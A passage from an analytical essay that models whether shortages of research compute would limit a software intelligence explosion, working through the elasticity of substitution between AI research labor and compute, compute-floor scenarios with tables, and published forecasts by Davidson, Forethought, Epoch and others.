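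This requires that good enough methods exist. With a thousand times the labor, the laboratory needs a method that gets 32 times as much out of each chip, and with a million times the labor it needs one that gets 1,000 times as much. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, derives the Cobb–Douglas result by assuming that ideas follow a Pareto distribution. In such a distribution, the same fraction of the ideas above any quality threshold are at least twice as good as the threshold, however high it is, so there are always better methods to find. If the laboratory's list of methods instead ends at B = 10, σ is 1 until labor has grown a hundredfold, then drops to 0.71, and the pace can never exceed 57.

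Nobody has checked whether ideas for saving research compute follow a Pareto distribution. Some of the limits described earlier, such as the need for two runs in any comparison, suggest that some kinds of these ideas will run out.

Even for whole economies, the long-run value of 1 isn't firmly established. Jones calls this assumption somewhat arbitrary, because there are many reasons for σ to be higher in the long run but no obvious reason for it to be exactly 1. He also points out that capital's share of income has shifted substantially in many countries and industries. For AI research, a small shortfall would matter, because a long-run σ of 0.9 still implies a speed ceiling, which is 512 when α is 0.5.

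### How quickly a laboratory could change its methods

Davidson applies Jones's idea to a sudden influx of millions of AI researchers. At first they would speed up progress only a little, because the laboratory's methods wouldn't suit them, but then they would redesign those methods. Firms take years or decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in "days or weeks", in which case the observed ρ would be close to zero.

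That seems reasonable for changes that take only thought and code, such as dividing up the work differently or analyzing old results. It's less convincing for methods that replace large experiments, because someone has to test those methods against large experiments. For example, a rule that predicts full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size isn't much use until full-scale runs have confirmed its predictions. Khatri and colleagues needed more than 400,000 GPU-hours to work out how to predict the later stages of reinforcement learning from the early ones, and thinking faster wouldn't have sped up those runs.

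Suppose a laboratory has enough research compute for ten full-scale runs a year, and a convincing test of a new method requires five of them. The test then takes six months, during which all other experiments stop. If runs at a tenth of full scale are convincing enough, the test takes 18 days.

The laboratory can also test a prediction rule on large runs it has already done, so the only new runs it needs are small ones. But laboratories mostly scale up ideas they already expect to work, so a rule that fits those runs could still fail on the unfamiliar ideas that AI researchers come up with.

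Jones's account is also about economies where computers and other equipment kept getting cheaper while firms adapted, whereas a laboratory in a software intelligence explosion would have to adapt with the chips it already has.

How long adaptation takes affects how a laboratory should measure σ. A trial that gives teams ten times the labor for a month measures σ under today's methods. If Jones is right, a trial that lets teams keep the labor for a year and redesign their work would measure a higher σ.

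### Experiments done by thought

The most extreme argument for a rise is the earlier thought experiment in which AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson concludes that ρ can't stay negative in the absolute limit.

That limit is very far off. If an AI model uses a trillion operations for each token it writes and takes ten tokens to work out one multiplication, it uses ten trillion operations on a calculation that a chip does in one. σ could therefore fall throughout the range that any laboratory will ever reach and rise again only beyond it.

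Theory is a practical way for labor to replace some compute, because someone who understands *why* a method works needn't calculate every step. The mathematics in *Tensor Programs V*, for example, let researchers find a good learning rate without searching for it in large models. Better AI mathematicians might find more results like that, but no one knows how many of a laboratory's experiments such results could replace.

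### Growing labor and a shrinking compute floor

The compute-floor model includes both forces. In it, m is the least research compute that one unit of progress requires. More labor lowers σ, while better methods raise it by lowering m. With a thousand times the labor and m at 0.1, the pace is 9.2 and σ is 0.54. If new methods cut m to 0.01, the pace rises to 28 and σ to 0.86. Extra labor alone could not have produced that pace, because the old methods cap it at 10. But σ remains below its starting value of 0.95, because m fell only 10-fold and would have had to fall 32-fold to offset the extra labor.

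How σ changes along the way depends on when the floor shrinks. The table shows three possible paths, with σ in brackets after the pace. On the steady path, the floor shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of labor. On the early path, it drops to 0.01 by the time labor has grown tenfold, then stays there. On the late path, it stays at 0.1 until labor has grown a hundredfold, then drops to 0.01 at a thousandfold and 0.0001 at a millionfold.

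| Labor | Steady improvement | Early improvement | Late improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.95) | 1 (0.95) | 1 (0.95) |
| 10 | 3.2 (0.95) | 3.3 (0.98) | 2.8 (0.86) |
| 100 | 10 (0.95) | 10 (0.95) | 6.4 (0.68) |
| 1,000 | 32 (0.95) | 28 (0.86) | 28 (0.86) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.95) | 99 (0.50) | 1,000 (0.95) |

With a thousand times the labor, the early and late paths have the same pace and the same σ, although σ is falling on the early path and rising on the late one. A forecaster couldn't tell which path the laboratory was on, even from a perfect measurement at that point. Measurements at other points could be misleading. On the early path, a forecaster who measured σ after the first tenfold increase in labor would find that it had risen to 0.98 and might dismiss the idea of a bottleneck. A forecaster who measured it after a hundredfold increase on the late path would predict a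 ceiling that later disappears.

A history of measurements would help more. The steady path requires the floor to shrink 3.2-fold with every tenfold increase in labor. A laboratory could check for this by recording each year the size of the smallest experiments that still predict full-scale results correctly.

On the early path, a burst of compute-saving methods would come soon after agents arrive, and then validation would take up a growing share of the laboratory's research compute. In this example, validation's share drops from 10 percent to 3 percent, then climbs to 28 percent with a thousand times the labor and 99 percent with a million times.

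On the late path, validation's share would first rise to 64 percent, while agents waited for chips and the laboratory still used methods designed for people. It would then fall as new methods arrived. Some signs suggest that laboratories haven't yet reorganized around AI labor. For example, Anthropic's agents spend 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. But this is weak evidence for the late path, because those agents are short of human attention, not chips.

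### What an explosion requires

Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for explosive growth in each of three cases. With φ for whether ideas get easier or harder to find, λ for the penalty on parallel work and γ for the weight on compute, the conditions are:

- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 if σ is exactly 1
- φ > 1 if σ is below 1

When σ is 1, research effort grows without limit but less than in proportion to labor, so only part of λ counts. The median assumptions in Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion correspond to φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. With these values, the sum is 1.35 if σ is above 1, so an explosion follows. The sum is 1.05 if σ is exactly 1, so an explosion only just follows, and 0.75 if σ is even slightly below 1, so an explosion doesn't follow.

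These conditions describe the long run, and much progress can happen before then. If AI does all the research, so that labor grows in proportion to software efficiency, progress speeds up for as long as a 1 percent increase in labor raises research effort by more than (1 − φ)/λ percent. That threshold is 0.42 percent on Forethought's assumptions. In the compute-floor model, progress stops speeding up when validation takes 29 percent of research compute, at a σ of 0.86.

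If research labor starts at 1 and the floor is 0.1, progress speeds up only until software has improved tenfold. With a floor of 0.01, it speeds up until software has improved about 1,000-fold, and with a floor of 0.001, about 100,000-fold. So if σ falls late, progress can speed up for a long time before the fall stops the acceleration.

An early fall in σ can prevent the acceleration from starting, because automation itself may greatly increase labor. Forethought assumes that full automation brings 900 times the labor. If the floor is still 0.1 at that point, σ has dropped to 0.54. Research effort jumps about ninefold, but because of the penalty for parallel work, progress becomes nearly four times as fast and then slows. If the floor has fallen to 0.001 instead, progress keeps speeding up until software has improved by another factor of about 110.

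### Cheaper experiments from better algorithms

Davidson argues that an intelligence explosion could still happen even if σ is below 1, because research needs experiments, not compute as such, and better algorithms let each experiment use less compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly points out that past improvements in algorithms made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

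If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run both twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Research effort then doubles, whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 in all three cases, and Forethought's assumptions easily meet it. In the compute-floor model, the floor would shrink in proportion to the growth in labor. This is faster than necessary to keep σ constant, so σ would rise toward 1.

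The reply works only if experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they improve the frontier model and the experiments by the same factor. An experiment that needs a tenth of the frontier model's compute still needs a tenth after the algorithms improve.

A laboratory could escape this for a while by training equally good models with less and less compute, rather than making them more capable. It would then have more AI researchers and run more experiments, though the researchers would not be smarter. The compute needed for an experiment may also fall more slowly than the compute needed for AI labor, since many experiments consist of training models while the labor consists of running them. With σ below 1, progress would be limited by whichever grows more slowly, labor or experiments.

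*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. On the limited data available, software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, and it's unclear whether they do.

### The forecasts and their assumptions

Epoch AI has made the most pessimistic forecast. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch takes the σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing as an example and concludes that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. But it says it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

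Davidson isn't sure how Epoch arrived at that figure, but Forethought's assumptions lead to a similar one. The table shows how much software improves before progress stops speeding up, if research follows a CES function with equal weights when AI takes over the research. Forethought's median for r, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort, is 1.2, and the top of its range is 3.6.

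| ρ | Improvement if r = 1.2 | Improvement if r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.3-fold | 96-fold |
| −0.2 | 5.4-fold | 9,200-fold |
| −0.1 | 29-fold | 84-million-fold |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

At median returns, Epoch is right about a ρ of −0.4. Davidson's favored range of −0.2 to 0 allows anything from a fivefold improvement to unlimited improvement. So his view that compute is unlikely to block an intelligence explosion in its early stages holds only if ρ is very near zero or returns are well above the median. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, which are closer to the table's pessimistic column.

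Davidson chose his range mainly by asking which speed ceilings are believable. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights, a ceiling of 32 corresponds to a ρ of −0.2. He grants that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

He tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, after accounting for compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (raw compute multiplied by software efficiency) in under a year, without more hardware. If software now improves threefold a year, progress would have to average about ten times today's pace. A ceiling of 6 times today's pace would rule that out, while a ceiling of 32 times would allow it. His forecast therefore depends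 on σ staying high until the pace has risen at least tenfold, and much less on what happens afterwards.

Forethought's later model gives about a 60 percent chance that software progress compresses more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten. The model fixes σ at 1, so these estimates don't account for a fall in σ.

#### Working backward from a smaller laboratory

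Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, whom Forethought credits with the idea, consider a frontier laboratory with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. If its progress would be much slower, then 900 times more labor than today might make progress much faster.

This is awkward for anyone who uses a CES function with a low σ. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, cutting labor by a factor of 900 slows research by a factor of about 190, while increasing labor by the same factor speeds research up by a factor of only 4.8. It would be an odd coincidence if today's laboratories were exactly at the point where extra labor stops being useful. A defender can reply that laboratories end up there because they keep buying whichever input is scarcer until both matter.

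But the thought experiment is a much weaker argument against a *falling* σ, because it involves removing labor, and the limit that a falling σ puts on research speed appears only when labor is added. In the compute-floor model with m at 0.1, cutting labor by a factor of 900 slows research by a factor of 29, almost the same as if σ were 1, while increasing labor by a factor of 900 speeds research up by a factor of only 9.

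A survey for *AI 2027* asked about compute instead. According to Forethought, AI researchers thought their progress would be 40 percent slower with only a tenth of the compute. If that holds for a whole laboratory, and ρ is −0.4, the weight on compute is only about 0.15 and the speed ceiling is over 100 instead of 6. But a researcher who loses chips can still learn from colleagues' experiments, so a laboratory that lost nine tenths of its compute would probably slow down by more than 40 percent.

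#### Forecasts based on AI's recent progress

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. They estimate that the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

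Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point, compounded. It is based on a fourfold gain in productivity reported by Anthropic's staff and the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 exceeds Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from February 2025. The estimate is probably too high, because the staff's figure is likely inflated and measures what people get done rather than research as a whole. If labor and compute have equal weight and σ is 1, four times the labor only doubles research effort, which is a gain of 4.4 percent per point.

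Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been growing, so it may reach the 15 percent threshold. If σ then falls, the gain could drop back below it, leaving only a temporary spurt.

In Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an explosion occurs in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't a probability, because he chose the range of inputs to span the published evidence. In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough and AI labor to become cheaper quickly enough. The second requirement is the tighter one in 80 percent of the simulations. His central estimate for it is 1.07, against a threshold of 1.

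Tadepalli's model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which could also prevent an explosion. The central estimate is so close to the threshold that even a mild shortage could lower the 49 percent considerably.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also published by Epoch, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence.
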